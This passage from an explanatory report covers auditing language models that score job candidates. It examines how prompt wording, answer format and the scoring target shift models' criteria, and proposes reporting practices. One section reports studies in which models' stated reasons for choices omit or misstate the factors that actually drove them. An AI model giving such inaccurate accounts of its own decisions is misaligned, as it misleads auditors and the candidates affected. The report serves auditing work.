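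Castleman and colleagues found that paraphrasing the prompt had a small effect on average but a large one on some models. They compared their original prompt with two paraphrases, one written by a person and one by a language model, after checking by hand that the meaning hadn't changed. With the human paraphrase, the share of unequal pairs in which a model chose the better candidate fell by an average of 0.06. GPT-5 stayed at 0.94 with all three prompts. Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model, fell from 0.96 to 0.87 with the language model's version and to 0.69 with the human one.

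Gemma seems to have become more likely to declare a tie, which is different from judging candidates badly. The share of unequal pairs it wrongly called ties rose from 0.04 to 0.31, which accounts for its entire loss of accuracy. When the candidates were equal, its share of correct ties rose from 0.37 to 0.89. The rewording probably changed how large a difference between candidates led Gemma to choose one. Like a shift in scale, it may have left the relative importance of the qualifications unchanged.

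The English wording doesn't reliably predict such changes. The original prompt told the model to abstain if the résumés "are equally qualified", while the machine's version told it to abstain if the candidates "appear equally qualified". Claude Sonnet 4 correctly declared a tie for 95% of equal pairs with the original prompt but only 72% with the new one, even though "appear" sounds like a slightly lower bar for a tie. Other words had changed too, so "appear" may not have been responsible. Castleman and colleagues call the differences between these two prompts "generally minimal", but a drop of 23 percentage points would matter to anyone using that model.

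Rewording can have a larger effect when it hints at what the test is about. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, studied which pronoun six open models would use for a person described only by a physical feature, such as long hair or a moustache. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it gave an instruction. To measure how far the answers moved between two prompts, they used half the sum of the changes in each pronoun's probability, ignoring plus and minus signs:

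shift = ½ × (|change in "he"| + |change in "she"| + |change in "they"|)

If "he" falls from 70% to 20% and "they" rises from 20% to 70%, the shift is ½ × (0.5 + 0 + 0.5), or 0.5. The average shift for most of the models was about that large. Models used "they" more and "he" less when the prompt resembled a bias test.

Many of these changes aren't pure paraphrases. One prompt asks for the "word" that comes to mind and another for the "gendered pronoun", which specifies the kind of answer expected. A stranger's long hair also gives the model very little information, whereas a nurse's résumé contains many facts that should keep a score steady. The study is more relevant as a warning about how prompts can signal to a model that it is being tested. If a question about "quality" looked more like a fairness test to a model than a question about "hiring", the racial gap might change for that reason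 alone.

Gao and Kreiss also found that the pronouns the models chose tended to show more bias than the probabilities the models gave each pronoun. This is probably the same exaggeration that occurs when a model must choose between candidates. A model that gives "he" only a slightly higher probability can choose it most of the time.

Older models could be sensitive to seemingly irrelevant changes in a prompt. In *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024) gave 12 models 2,016 multiple-choice questions about gender stereotypes. One question describes a man and a woman who are late for a board meeting and asks which of them was the secretary. The researchers used nine versions of the prompt, which differed only in the opening instruction and in whether the options had capital or small letters. When the text contained the answer,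 a model's highest and lowest bias scores differed by about 13 to 34 points, depending on the model, on a scale from −100 to 100.

Showing the models four worked examples reduced this spread in most cases. For one version of Llama 2, it fell from 34 points to 8. But even with the examples, most of the models answered only about a third of these questions correctly, as expected from guessing among three options. There is little reason to expect guesses to stay the same when the layout changes. These models date from 2022 and 2023 and are much weaker than those in the recent hiring studies, so their results are a poor guide to how much wording matters now.

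Rewording a résumé can also change a model's decisions, even when the question stays the same. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) had six small open models score résumés that presented the same facts in different ways, such as bullet points, paragraphs or more polished prose. Depending on the model, this changed the outcome of about 29–46% of comparisons between two candidates. These changes included corrections of wrong decisions as well as new mistakes.

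Chat models are trained on user messages surrounded by special markers. When Chen and Xiao added these markers to a prompt for Llama-3.1-8B without changing the question, the share of pairs in which it scored the stronger candidate higher rose from 62% to 78%. An audit that sends a model text without the markers may therefore get different results from a recruitment product that includes them, even if both use the same model and wording.

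### Why a paraphrase can't stand in for a new target

A paraphrase test checks whether a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded but its meaning stays the same. Replacing "quality score" with "hiring probability" may change the right answer. A model that understood both questions perfectly would ignore a paraphrase but respond to the new target. However, a model that gave each nurse one general rating, whatever the hospital asked, would also pass the paraphrase test. Passing therefore can't show whether a model would give distance more weight in a hiring probability than in a quality score.

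The paraphrase studies also didn't test whether rewording changes what the scores measure. Vohra and Ravikiran found that rewording had little effect on the average rating or on the gap between Black and White names, but they didn't check whether it changed the weight given to experience. Castleman and colleagues counted all relevant qualifications equally, and their pairs of equally qualified candidates differed only in wording and in signs of race or gender. They didn't systematically vary anything, such as a long commute, that might make a candidate refuse the job.

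Paraphrases still show how much a model's answers move when the judgement stays the same. For example, a model might take 0.1 and 0.4 points off the score of a nurse who lives far away when asked two versions of a quality question, and 0.5 points when asked about hiring probability. Ordinary sensitivity to wording might explain that difference, but it would be a much less convincing explanation if the hiring-probability question led the model to take off 2 points. The estimate of ordinary variation has to come from the same model, because an average across nine models would badly understate how much Gemma 3 12B's answers can move.

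Results are even harder to interpret when the format and the target change together. Vohra and Ravikiran ask about an application's "priority" in their rating prompt, but in their yes-or-no prompt they ask whether to "shortlist" it. An application might have high priority because a recruiter should look at it soon, whereas shortlisting means putting the person forward for an interview. If experience counted for more in one set of answers, the cause could be either the new word or the new format. They also use "priority" in their ranking prompt, so their main comparison, between rating and ranking, avoids this problem. Hoffmann and colleagues also describe their ranking experiment as keeping the same target.

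Roy and colleagues also changed the judgement along with the answer format. The score was for "suitability", while the yes-or-no question was whether to shortlist or reject. An engineer who lacks three skills is less suitable but may still be worth an interview, especially if few people have applied. So it may have been reasonable for MiniMax-M3 to keep shortlisting that résumé as its score fell. The imperfect match between scores and decisions for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B could also reflect the difference between being suitable and deserving an interview. An auditor could test this by asking the same models for a yes or no about suitability and a 0–100 score for how strongly they would recommend an interview.

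## How can an auditor tell whether wording changed the criteria?

An auditor can test for changed criteria by combining existing methods. Hoffmann and colleagues used a factorial design to measure implicit weights, Kessler and colleagues told employers to assume that a candidate would accept an offer, and Vohra and Ravikiran planted differences in their data to see what their analysis could detect. Nobody appears to have combined these methods to compare hiring questions, so the test described here is a proposal and the scores in its examples are invented.

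### Four questions about the same nurses

Suppose a hospital needs nurses to staff its telephone advice line on site. The auditor shows a model one application at a time and asks it to answer one of four questions with a number from 0 to 100.

| Target | Question |
|---|---|
| Quality | How well could this nurse do the job? |
| Fit | How well does this nurse match what the hospital wants? |
| Hiring probability | How likely is this nurse to be hired? |
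| Hiring probability, acceptance assumed | How likely is this nurse to be hired, assuming the nurse would accept an offer? |

The auditor keeps the rest of the prompt the same, including the model's role, because Bhargava and colleagues found that casting a model as the decision-maker could change its answer. The auditor sends each question in a separate request so that the model can't adjust one score to match another.

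The quality and hiring answers could differ for many reasons, because a hiring probability can reflect competition, price and the employer's prejudices as well as whether the candidate would accept. The last two questions differ only in the clause about acceptance, so comparing them gives the most direct evidence of whether the model's answer accounts for the chance that the candidate would refuse.

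If a model's probabilities are correct, its answer to the plain hiring question divided by its answer to the question that assumes acceptance equals the probability that the nurse would accept. For nurse A, the correct answers are 24 and 80, so the probability of acceptance is 24 ÷ 80, or 0.3. If a model answers 60 to both questions, it is leaving out acceptance. If it gives a higher number for the plain question, its answers are inconsistent, because assuming the nurse would accept can't make a hire less likely.

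The acceptance clause rules out a refusal by the nurse, but it could also raise the model's estimate of the chance of an offer, because a hospital that expects a refusal may never make an offer. The difference between the two answers includes both effects.

Extra words can also affect a model regardless of their meaning. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small open models answer factual questions by choosing among options that each had a short profile. Adding an irrelevant sentence to an option's profile changed the models' choices more often when they had just rejected that option by name than when they hadn't mentioned it. An auditor therefore needs a control version of the hiring question with a clause that should make no difference, such as "assuming the application arrived on time". Only a change larger than the one this clause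 produces counts as evidence about acceptance.

### Candidates who differ in skill and willingness

The applications have to vary in ways that affect quality and in ways that affect acceptance. Few details affect only one.

| Detail in the application | Mainly bears on | May also suggest |
|---|---|---|
| No training in telephone triage | Quality | Few other options, so keener to accept |
| Would prefer to work from home | Fit and acceptance | Less committed to the team |
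| Has an offer from another hospital | Acceptance | Good enough for another employer to want |
| Would rather nurse children | Acceptance | Less motivated, or likely to leave soon |
| Sings in a choir | Neither | Perhaps sociable |

The competing offer and the preference for children's nursing should push a quality score in opposite directions. If both lower the plain hiring probability but matter much less when the model assumes the candidate would accept the job, perceived quality probably doesn't explain the drop. The preference could still matter a little even then, because a nurse who accepts reluctantly may not stay.

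The choir is included to catch a model or an analysis that reacts to any detail, even an irrelevant one. Freedman and Toni (2026) ran a similar check in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, in which they had models choose between drugs described by four attributes, such as efficacy and safety. In two control versions, they replaced the durability attribute with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. Their analysis identified the substituted attribute as the main reason for the choice in under 2% of cases.

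The auditor should also ask the model directly how likely each nurse is to accept an offer, as Kessler and colleagues did with employers. If a competing offer doesn't lower its estimate, the model isn't treating that offer as a sign that the nurse will refuse, and the main comparison is unlikely to show anything.

With five details that are each present or absent, a full factorial design has 2⁵ = 32 versions of a résumé, so ten starting résumés give 320 applications. The auditor writes eight paraphrases of each of six questions (the four questions, the control version and the acceptance question), for a total of 48 wordings. Sending every application with every wording takes 15,360 requests, well under half the number Vohra and Ravikiran sent. Each wording must get the full set of applications, because in their paraphrase test an uneven assignment of names briefly looked like a racial effect.

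An auditor also has to check that the software reads the replies correctly. In 17.1% of the replies where this could be checked, one of Rastogi's programs recorded a model as choosing the option it had just rejected. Left uncorrected, the error would have raised the number of significant results from four to six.

### The regression

The analysis estimates all the weights at once, and how each one changes with the question:

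score = α + θ_q + Σ β_k x_k + Σ φ_qk x_k + ε

The terms α, β, x and ε mean the same as in the freelancer regression. The reference nurse has none of the five details, and θ_q is the number of points question q adds to that nurse's quality score. The weight of detail k is β_k under the quality question and β_k + φ_qk under question q, so the interaction φ_qk is the change in weight.

Hoffmann and colleagues used an equation of this form to compare groups of freelancers. To adapt it, an auditor only has to replace the group variable with one for the question's wording. They point out that separate regressions would give the same differences in weights. The combined equation also allows a statistical test of each difference.

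The 15,360 scores are not independent, because each starting résumé and each wording appears hundreds of times. If the model happens to score one starting résumé highly, it will score all its versions highly. Margins of error that don't account for both kinds of repetition will be far too small.

### Why unequal weights don't prove a criteria shift

Suppose that under the quality question, the skills gap (no training in telephone triage) has a weight of −0.8 points out of ten and the remote mismatch (a preference for working from home) has a weight of −0.2. On the 0–100 scale, these weights are −8 and −2. The table shows two possible results for the hiring question.

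| | Quality question | Hiring question: scale shift | Hiring question: criteria shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of skills gap | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Weight of remote mismatch | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Remote mismatch ÷ skills gap | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Change in skills weight (φ) | – | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Change in remote weight (φ) | – | +0.1 | −0.3 |

In the scale shift, both weights halve. With enough data, both interactions would be statistically significant, but a skills gap still matters four times as much as a remote mismatch, so the model has only squeezed its scores closer together. In the criteria shift, the remote mismatch now matters more than the skills gap. The skills weight changes by +0.4 in both cases, so an auditor can't distinguish them by looking at that interaction alone.

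The auditor can test for the difference by fitting a second, stricter equation:

score = α_q + s_q × Σ β_k x_k + ε

This equation allows each question its own starting point α_q and stretching factor s_q, but keeps the weights in the same proportions. The factor is 1 for the quality question and 0.5 in the scale shift. No single factor can turn −0.8 and −0.2 into −0.4 and −0.5. If the first equation fits better than the second by more than its extra flexibility would produce by chance, the proportions have changed.

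With two attributes, the auditor can multiply each attribute's quality weight by the other's hiring weight and subtract one product from the other. This avoids dividing by a weight close to zero, such as the weights Hoffmann and colleagues found for developers' names. The difference is (−0.8 × −0.1) − (−0.2 × −0.4) = 0 for the scale shift and (−0.8 × −0.5) − (−0.2 × −0.4) = 0.32 for the criteria shift.

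A single summary number can hide a criteria shift. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, compares sets of weights by cosine similarity, which ignores scale and equals 1 when the proportions are identical. The similarity is 1 for the scale shift and about 0.80 for the criteria shift. If the nurses also differed in experience, with a weight of −2.25 under both questions, the similarity for the criteria shift would rise to about 0.98, even though the hospital would still be treating a wish to work from home as worse than a gap in skills. The similarity rises because the one large, unchanged weight dominates the calculation.

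### Is the change larger than ordinary wording noise?

An auditor can check whether a shift in criteria could come from incidental phrasing by fitting the weights separately for each of the eight paraphrases. If the weights on remote mismatch under the quality paraphrases mostly overlap with those under the hiring paraphrases, incidental phrasing remains a plausible explanation.

To test the acceptance clause more sensitively, the auditor can compare each hiring paraphrase with its twin, which is identical except for the clause. Phrasing that affects both twins equally then cancels out. If the clause had no effect, the difference within each pair would be equally likely to go either way, and all eight would go the same way about once in 128 tries (2 ÷ 2⁸). With only four pairs, that would happen once in eight tries, which is too often to be convincing. Adding thousands of résumés wouldn't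 make up for having too few wordings.

### Who gets an interview

A hospital will also want to know whether the two wordings would lead it to interview different nurses. The next table shows four kinds of nurse, and a hypothetical pool of 40 applicants has ten of each. Their scores follow from the weights above and from a reference nurse who scores 8 for quality and 7 for hiring probability.

| Nurse | Quality | Hiring: scale shift | Hiring: criteria shift |
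|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 8.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Remote mismatch | 7.8 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Skills gap | 7.2 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Both problems | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.1 |

If the hospital interviews the top 20, the scale shift doesn't change who gets an interview. The criteria shift replaces the ten nurses who want to work from home with the ten who lack training, so half the interviews go to different people. Even so, the rank correlation is 0.8, where 1 means that two scores put the candidates in the same order.

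A scale shift can also matter if the hospital uses a fixed cut-off. With a cut-off of 7.5, 20 nurses would get interviews based on the quality score and none based on the hiring probability.

Real applicants may seldom mention working from home, so the number of interviews that go to different candidates is more informative if the auditor also runs the questions on a realistic pool. Two paraphrases of the quality question will probably also produce slightly different shortlists, and the auditor can use that difference as a baseline.

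A model's decisions can improve while its criteria move further from the intended ones. When *JudgeProfile* gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, a list of six attributes to consider, the model's agreement with reference preferences rose from 63.8% to 66.8%, but the relative weights it gave to attributes moved slightly further from the target. So a hospital that gets better shortlists after rewriting its question can't assume that the model now applies the criteria in the new wording.

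### Too many tests, and tests that find nothing

Comparing five weights under the quality question with those under each of the other three questions takes 15 tests. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level would be about 54%. The auditor can reduce this risk by naming one main test before collecting any data. A natural choice is to test whether the competing offer affects the plain hiring probability more than the probability that assumes the candidate would accept.

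The other tests need a correction for the number of tests run. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value (the probability of a result at least that extreme if there is no real effect) by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. In Rastogi's study, the comparison the experiment was mainly designed to make had a p-value of 0.035, which would normally count as significant. After Holm's correction for 12 tests, it was 0.24. Vohra and Ravikiran used the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results a study reports as findings.

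An auditor who finds no difference between two questions may have missed a real one, so the auditor needs an equivalence test to claim that both questions use the same criteria. The auditor first chooses a margin, in advance, for how much change is too small to matter. The hospital might decide, for example, that the ratio of the remote weight to the skills weight can move by 0.1 either way without affecting more than one or two interviews. The auditor then checks whether the whole 90% interval for the change lies inside the margin.

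| Interval for the change in the ratio | Conclusion with a margin of ±0.1 |
|---|---|
| +0.80 to +1.20 | The criteria changed by more than the margin |
| +0.02 to +0.08 | The criteria probably changed, but too little to matter |
| −0.06 to +0.05 | Any change is too small to matter |
| −0.15 to +0.20 | The data can't settle it |

Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring ratings resembled the second row. Before correction for multiple tests, the small advantage for Black applicants was just distinguishable from zero, and the equivalence test showed that it was smaller than their margin of 0.090 points. Their first ranking data were closer to the last row, because those data could rule out only a penalty larger than 0.174 positions and the margin was 0.067. They needed the 3,000 extra requests to bring that limit below the margin.

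Before collecting data, the auditor can estimate how small an effect the test is likely to detect. By a standard rule, a test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error. The standard error of the rating gap in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring data was 0.023 points, so their test had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.064 points. Detecting a gap half that size as reliably usually takes about four times as much data.

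To check the analysis, the auditor can take a copy of the hiring scores, subtract 0.3 points from every nurse with a competing offer, and see whether the regression recovers a change of about 0.3. The auditor can also check the model by adding an instruction to lower the score of any nurse who seems likely to refuse, then seeing whether the penalty for a competing offer grows. If it doesn't, finding no effect in the main comparison is only weak evidence that the model normally ignores whether a nurse would accept.

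### Do the scores measure what their labels say?

A criteria shift would show that two questions produce different measurements, but not that the quality score measures quality or that the hiring probability measures the chance of a hire. To test such claims, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. Measures of the same trait should agree across methods (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should not agree too closely (discriminant validity).

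A 1934 study shows why a single method isn't enough. Schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty, and the two ratings correlated at 0.74. The courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. The ratings reflected how the children felt about one another, or something else about the rating method, much more than they reflected courtesy.

For the hospital, the traits could be quality and acceptance probability. The methods could be a 0–100 score and a series of choices between two nurses, scored by how often each nurse is chosen. The table gives two invented sets of results.

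| Correlation between | Encouraging | Worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Quality by score and by choice | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Acceptance by score and by choice | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Quality and acceptance, both by score | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Quality by score, acceptance by choice | 0.10 | 0.45 |

In the worrying case, a nurse's quality score predicts her acceptance score better than it predicts how she does when the model chooses between candidates on quality. The answer format, or a general impression that the format brings out, then affects the scores more than what the auditor asked about does.

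Comparing quality scores with acceptance probability is a better test here than comparing them with hiring probability, which should rise with quality anyway. Campbell and Fiske recommend including traits that should be unrelated, and the factorial design varies skill and willingness independently. In a real candidate pool, skill and willingness might be related, so a high correlation between the scores might be correct.

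Paraphrases can't serve as the two methods, because Campbell and Fiske call agreement between very similar methods reliability and reserve validity for agreement between very different ones. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), which proposes using the matrix to evaluate language models, nevertheless treats direct questions, paraphrases and translations as separate methods. Even a score and a choice from the same model may both reflect that model's misconceptions, so records of which nurses accepted real offers would be a much more independent check on its acceptance estimates.

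*EviDial* (2026) provides an example from automated depression assessment, covering nine symptoms and five assessment protocols. The average correlation was 0.74 for the same symptom under different protocols and 0.31 for different symptoms under the same protocol. This pattern is encouraging, but according to the paper, the correlations do not independently confirm construct validity. The 0.31 average also hides a large difference between languages, with a correlation of 0.51 for Chinese-language cases and 0.05 for English-language ones.

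The term "discriminant validity" has another meaning in some hiring research. Castleman and colleagues use it for a model's ability to ignore irrelevant details, such as race, when two candidates are equally qualified. A model could pass their test and still give a candidate the same score for quality and for willingness to accept a job offer.

### People's criteria also depend on how they answer

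Human judges also weight criteria differently depending on how they are asked. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 2012; first published in 1988) describes people choosing between two candidates for an engineering job, one with better technical knowledge and one who was better at human relations. They were told that technical knowledge was more important, and about two thirds chose the technical candidate. Other people saw the same problem with one score missing and filled in the number that would make the candidates equally good. Their answers implied that only about a third would prefer the technical candidate.

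Tversky and colleagues concluded that people give more weight to the more important attribute when they choose between options than when they match one option to another. In a later research report, Tversky described such effects as perhaps the main evidence that people construct their preferences when asked, rather than recalling existing ones. So a language model that changes its criteria with the answer format isn't necessarily behaving unusually.

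The response scale may also affect how much weight each attribute gets. In *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, Slovic, Griffin and Tversky found that people predicting market values and course grades gave an attribute more weight when it matched the scale of the answer. If models behave similarly, a client's five-star review could count for more when the model has to rate candidates from one to five stars. Using a 0–100 scale for all four questions keeps this effect constant, and describing the nurses' attributes in words should make it smaller.

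Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) later challenged the idea that the weights change. They had people judge gambles either by rating their attractiveness or by naming a price they would pay. People ranked the gambles in a different order when they gave prices than when they gave ratings. Changing the mix of good and bad gambles altered the spacing of the answers but hardly affected their order, much as a scale shift would. Mellers and colleagues argued that people might value the prizes and the odds the same way in both tasks but combine them differently, adding them for a rating and multiplying them for a price.

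A model could do the same with skill and willingness. Suppose a skills gap halves a nurse's chance of an offer from 0.8 to 0.4, and a competing offer halves the chance that she accepts. Under the question that assumes acceptance, the skills gap lowers her score by 40 points out of 100. Under the plain hiring question, it lowers her score by 40 points if she is certain to accept, but by only 20 if she has the competing offer. The average weight of the skills gap falls to 30 points, although the model still treats the gap as halving her chance of an offer.

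The factorial design can reveal this because it includes nurses with every combination of the two details. The auditor checks whether a competing offer takes more points from strong nurses than from weak ones, then repeats the regression with the logarithm of the score, where halving any score subtracts the same amount. If the weight on skills falls when scores are in points but stays constant when they are in logarithms, the model is probably multiplying the two considerations. The competing offer would still be a new criterion in the plain hiring probability.

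### Why not ask the model for its reasons?

A model's explanation of which criteria it used would be much easier to get, but it can mislead in two ways. According to *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), it can omit something that affected the answer or cite something that didn't. In the paper's example, a model compares a 54-year-old man with a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job and judges the woman more qualified, by 74% to 26%. An explanation that mentioned only their personalities would be incomplete if age or gender had affected the answer.

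Freedman and Toni measured how often stated reasons match behaviour. They had models from four families choose between two drugs, policies or software products, each described by four attributes, and name the attribute that mattered most. A regression on the models' earlier choices predicted 80% of their new ones. The models named the attribute that the regression identified as most influential only 61% of the time. The match ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano choosing software with little reasoning to 85% for GPT-5-mini choosing policies with more reasoning.

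These figures are well above what random naming would produce, so the reasons contain some information. The regression could also be wrong about which attribute matters most, and when two attributes matter almost equally, naming the second is a minor error. But a shift in criteria might be just that kind of change in which attribute comes first.

When a model said it had rejected an option because the option's profile lacked some fact, Rastogi tested that reason by adding a sentence that supplied the fact and asking again. In one run, this changed the model's choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. When only one of the two sentences had an effect, it was the relevant one about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant one. Two other runs, one with different models and one with more options, didn't clearly confirm the result. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile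 already contained the fact that the model called missing.

*Self-Interpretability* (2025), however, offers evidence that language models can describe the processes behind their decisions. The researchers trained models to make choices, such as which of two flats to buy, according to particular weights. They then asked the models to report those weights and compared the reports with thousands of actual choices. Success on this test wouldn't guarantee that an ordinary model can explain a hiring score, and an auditor would still have to measure the weights to know whether the model's report was right.

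Asking a model for reasons can change its scores. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), models rated the same cover letters on the same scales with and without first giving a rationale, and the ratings shifted considerably. The main test should either leave reasons out or ask for them in the same way under all four questions.

The model's stated reasons are still useful for deciding what to test next. If the model writes that a nurse may not want to work on site, the auditor can add a line to one copy of her application saying that she is happy to, add an irrelevant line of the same length to another copy, and compare the scores under both hiring questions.

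## What should a hiring audit report about its questions?

An audit of a model's scores for candidate quality may not apply to a hospital whose software prompts the model for a hiring probability. The hospital can notice the mismatch only if the auditor reports the question used in the audit along with the result.

### The reporting list

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The target, in words | Whether a racial gap makes a score inaccurate depends on what the score is supposed to measure |
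| The full prompt, including the model's role | Making the model the decision-maker, or forbidding ties, can change its answers |
| The scale and its anchors (descriptions of particular scores) | Without anchors, a 7 could mean a 70% chance or "fairly good" |
| The answer format | A forced choice can exaggerate a small difference, and a yes or no can hide one |
| The model's version, settings and provider | Different releases of one model can give different results |
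| The language of the prompt | A translation can change the target |
| Every paraphrase tried | The spread of results shows how much the answers move when the target stays the same |
| Results for each question separately | An average can hide differences between questions |
| The question used in deployment | The audit may not apply to any other question |

A label such as "suitability" doesn't fully describe what a score is meant to measure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring, state what the definition leaves out, and measure any components separately. For a hiring probability, an auditor who followed this advice would ask the model separately how likely the candidate is to get an offer and how likely they are to accept it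 if they do.

Publishing a prompt lets readers find problems that the researchers didn't mention. For example, Gaebler and colleagues' prompt used a single rating for both a teacher's quality and a recommendation to hire. The published text has to match the prompt the model received, but the ranking prompt in the Malt study was misprinted. Hoffmann and colleagues published their French prompt only in English translation, so readers can't check whether the original was as vague as the translation about who decides.

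Gao and colleagues report many of these details for their audit of 14 models. They print the instructions, set the temperature to zero, and say they turned off hidden reasoning for OpenAI's GPT-5 models. A recruitment product might leave reasoning on and get different answers. They also name the three services through which they reached the models. This is useful because two providers can offer the same model with materially different capabilities, as the International Network warns. However, Gao and colleagues used the same wording throughout, so their experiment can't show that a model's bias depends partly on "how it is prompted", as they conclude.

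An audit should report results for each question separately because gaps can cancel out when averaged. If White nurses score 0.3 points above Black nurses on hiring probability and 0.3 points below them on quality, the average gap is zero, even though the groups differ on both questions.

The auditor should quote the deployed question exactly and give the date. If the hospital later rewords the question, readers can see that the audit covers an older version.

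### What current guidance says about prompts

Several voluntary guides to reporting language-model evaluations appeared in 2025 and 2026. The International Network gives the most detailed advice on prompts. It tells evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and to record the prompt templates, model version, provider and settings. Evaluators who revise a prompt should note what they changed, why, and how the results changed. They should also make the test as close to real use as is practical. A hospital would do this by testing the prompt in its own software.

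Canada's innovation department, ISED, makes similar points in a blog post for the same network, *What information should AI evaluators share?* It warns that a prompt's language and style can be "a determining factor" in the results, and asks evaluators to disclose their prompts, model version, temperature and confidence intervals. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, for example, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 74% to 89%.

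The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued two relevant drafts. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first, a guide to setting objectives for language model tests, running them and reporting the results. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) presents the second, a set of templates from July for documenting models. The basic model template requires only information that identifies the model. The entry on evaluation, which can describe how the testers worked, is optional.

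The templates also cover only a model's architecture and parameters (the numbers it learned in training), not the system built around it, which includes a hospital's prompt. A developer could therefore complete a template correctly without mentioning any hiring question.

*Audit Cards* (2025) lists six kinds of context that readers need: the auditor's identity, the scope, the methods, access to resources, the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed the work. Most of the reports it analysed left out important details, such as the auditors' conflicts of interest.

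A hiring audit needs to go further than this guidance. The International Network asks evaluators to record changes to a prompt, but not to test paraphrases of the final version or compare different targets. Its guide mainly covers what models can do and excludes tests of how they tend to behave. A test of whether a model marks down nurses who live far away arguably measures behaviour, so an auditor has to borrow from the guide and add to it.

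A software company may also object to publishing its prompt. Publication would help competitors and let applicants tailor their applications to the prompt. If applicants knew it asked how likely they were to accept an offer, they might all say they could start immediately. ISED suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to a system's owners. A recruitment company could adapt this by giving the auditor the full prompt and publishing only the target and main criteria.

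### How the question can change an impact ratio

New York City's rules for Local Law 144 provide a simple way to compare groups when a hiring tool produces scores:

scoring rate = share of the group scoring above the median of the whole sample

impact ratio = group's scoring rate ÷ highest group's scoring rate

Suppose a hospital's model scores 100 nurses from group A and 100 from group B, and no two nurses get the same score. Then exactly 100 of the 200 score above the median.

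| Question | Group A above median | Group B above median | Impact ratio for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Hiring probability | 56 | 44 | 0.79 |

The second ratio is below 0.8, the four-fifths benchmark that US agencies have traditionally used as a sign of possible discrimination. A net change of six nurses in each group was enough to bring it there. This could happen if nurses in group B lived farther away on average and the model's scores reflected distance only when the question was about hiring. It could also happen if the model predicted more refusals from one group, as the Pennsylvania employers did when they gave White women lower acceptance ratings.

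A scale shift can't cause this change, because the median moves with the scores and the same nurses stay above it. Incidental phrasing could cause it, so the auditor still needs to run the paraphrase test.

With groups this small, chance could also explain the 0.79. If the two groups' scores followed the same pattern, a ratio below 0.8 would occur about 12% of the time. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.59 to 1.04 for the hiring question and 0.76 to 1.32 for the quality question, so even the quality question's ratio of 1 doesn't rule out a gap that would fail the benchmark.

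The median also may not be the cut-off that matters. If the hospital interviews only the top 20 nurses, group B could make up half the nurses above the median but get very few of the interviews.

Tied scores cause a further problem, which appears in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025). The researchers work for Eightfold, a recruitment software company, and compared its own scoring model with nine LLMs on about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs. The lowest impact ratio for any racial group was 0.957 with Eightfold's model and between 0.640 and 0.809 with the LLMs.

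The paper defines the scoring rate as the percentage of candidates who score above the median, which can't exceed 50% for the whole sample. But GPT-4o's rate was about 68% for both men and women, so the calculation evidently included candidates who scored exactly the median, as it did for Eightfold's model, according to the paper.

Counting scores equal to the median along with those above it can change which group has the lower rate. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 nurses. In group A, 30 score above the median and 40 score exactly the median. In group B, 20 score above the median and 55 score exactly the median. Counting only the nurses above the median gives rates of 30% for A and 20% for B, so B has an impact ratio of 0.67. Including the ties gives 70% and 75%, so A has the lower rate, with a ratio of 0.93. Ties are common on a scale of 1 to 5, so the auditor should report whether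 the rates include them.

An audit should measure a model's accuracy against the same quality that the question asked it to judge. In the same study, Anzenberg and colleagues asked the LLMs how relevant a résumé was to a job description, but measured accuracy by whether the candidate had reached a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or a hire. A model that judged relevance perfectly would look inaccurate if employers often chose people for other reasons.

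### What the law requires

The table covers New York City's rules as adopted in 2023, the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, and the 1978 US guidelines on employee selection.

| | Local Law 144 | EU AI Act | US guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the employer publish the question? | No | No | No |
| Must anyone state the target? | Not directly | Yes, in documents for authorities and employers | In a validation report, if the employer needs one |
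| Must anyone validate the score? | No | The supplier must test the system against its intended purpose | Generally yes, if the procedure has an adverse impact |

Under Local Law 144, an employer can use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined. The employer must publish the rates and ratios, the number of applicants and the source of the data. It must also tell candidates which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

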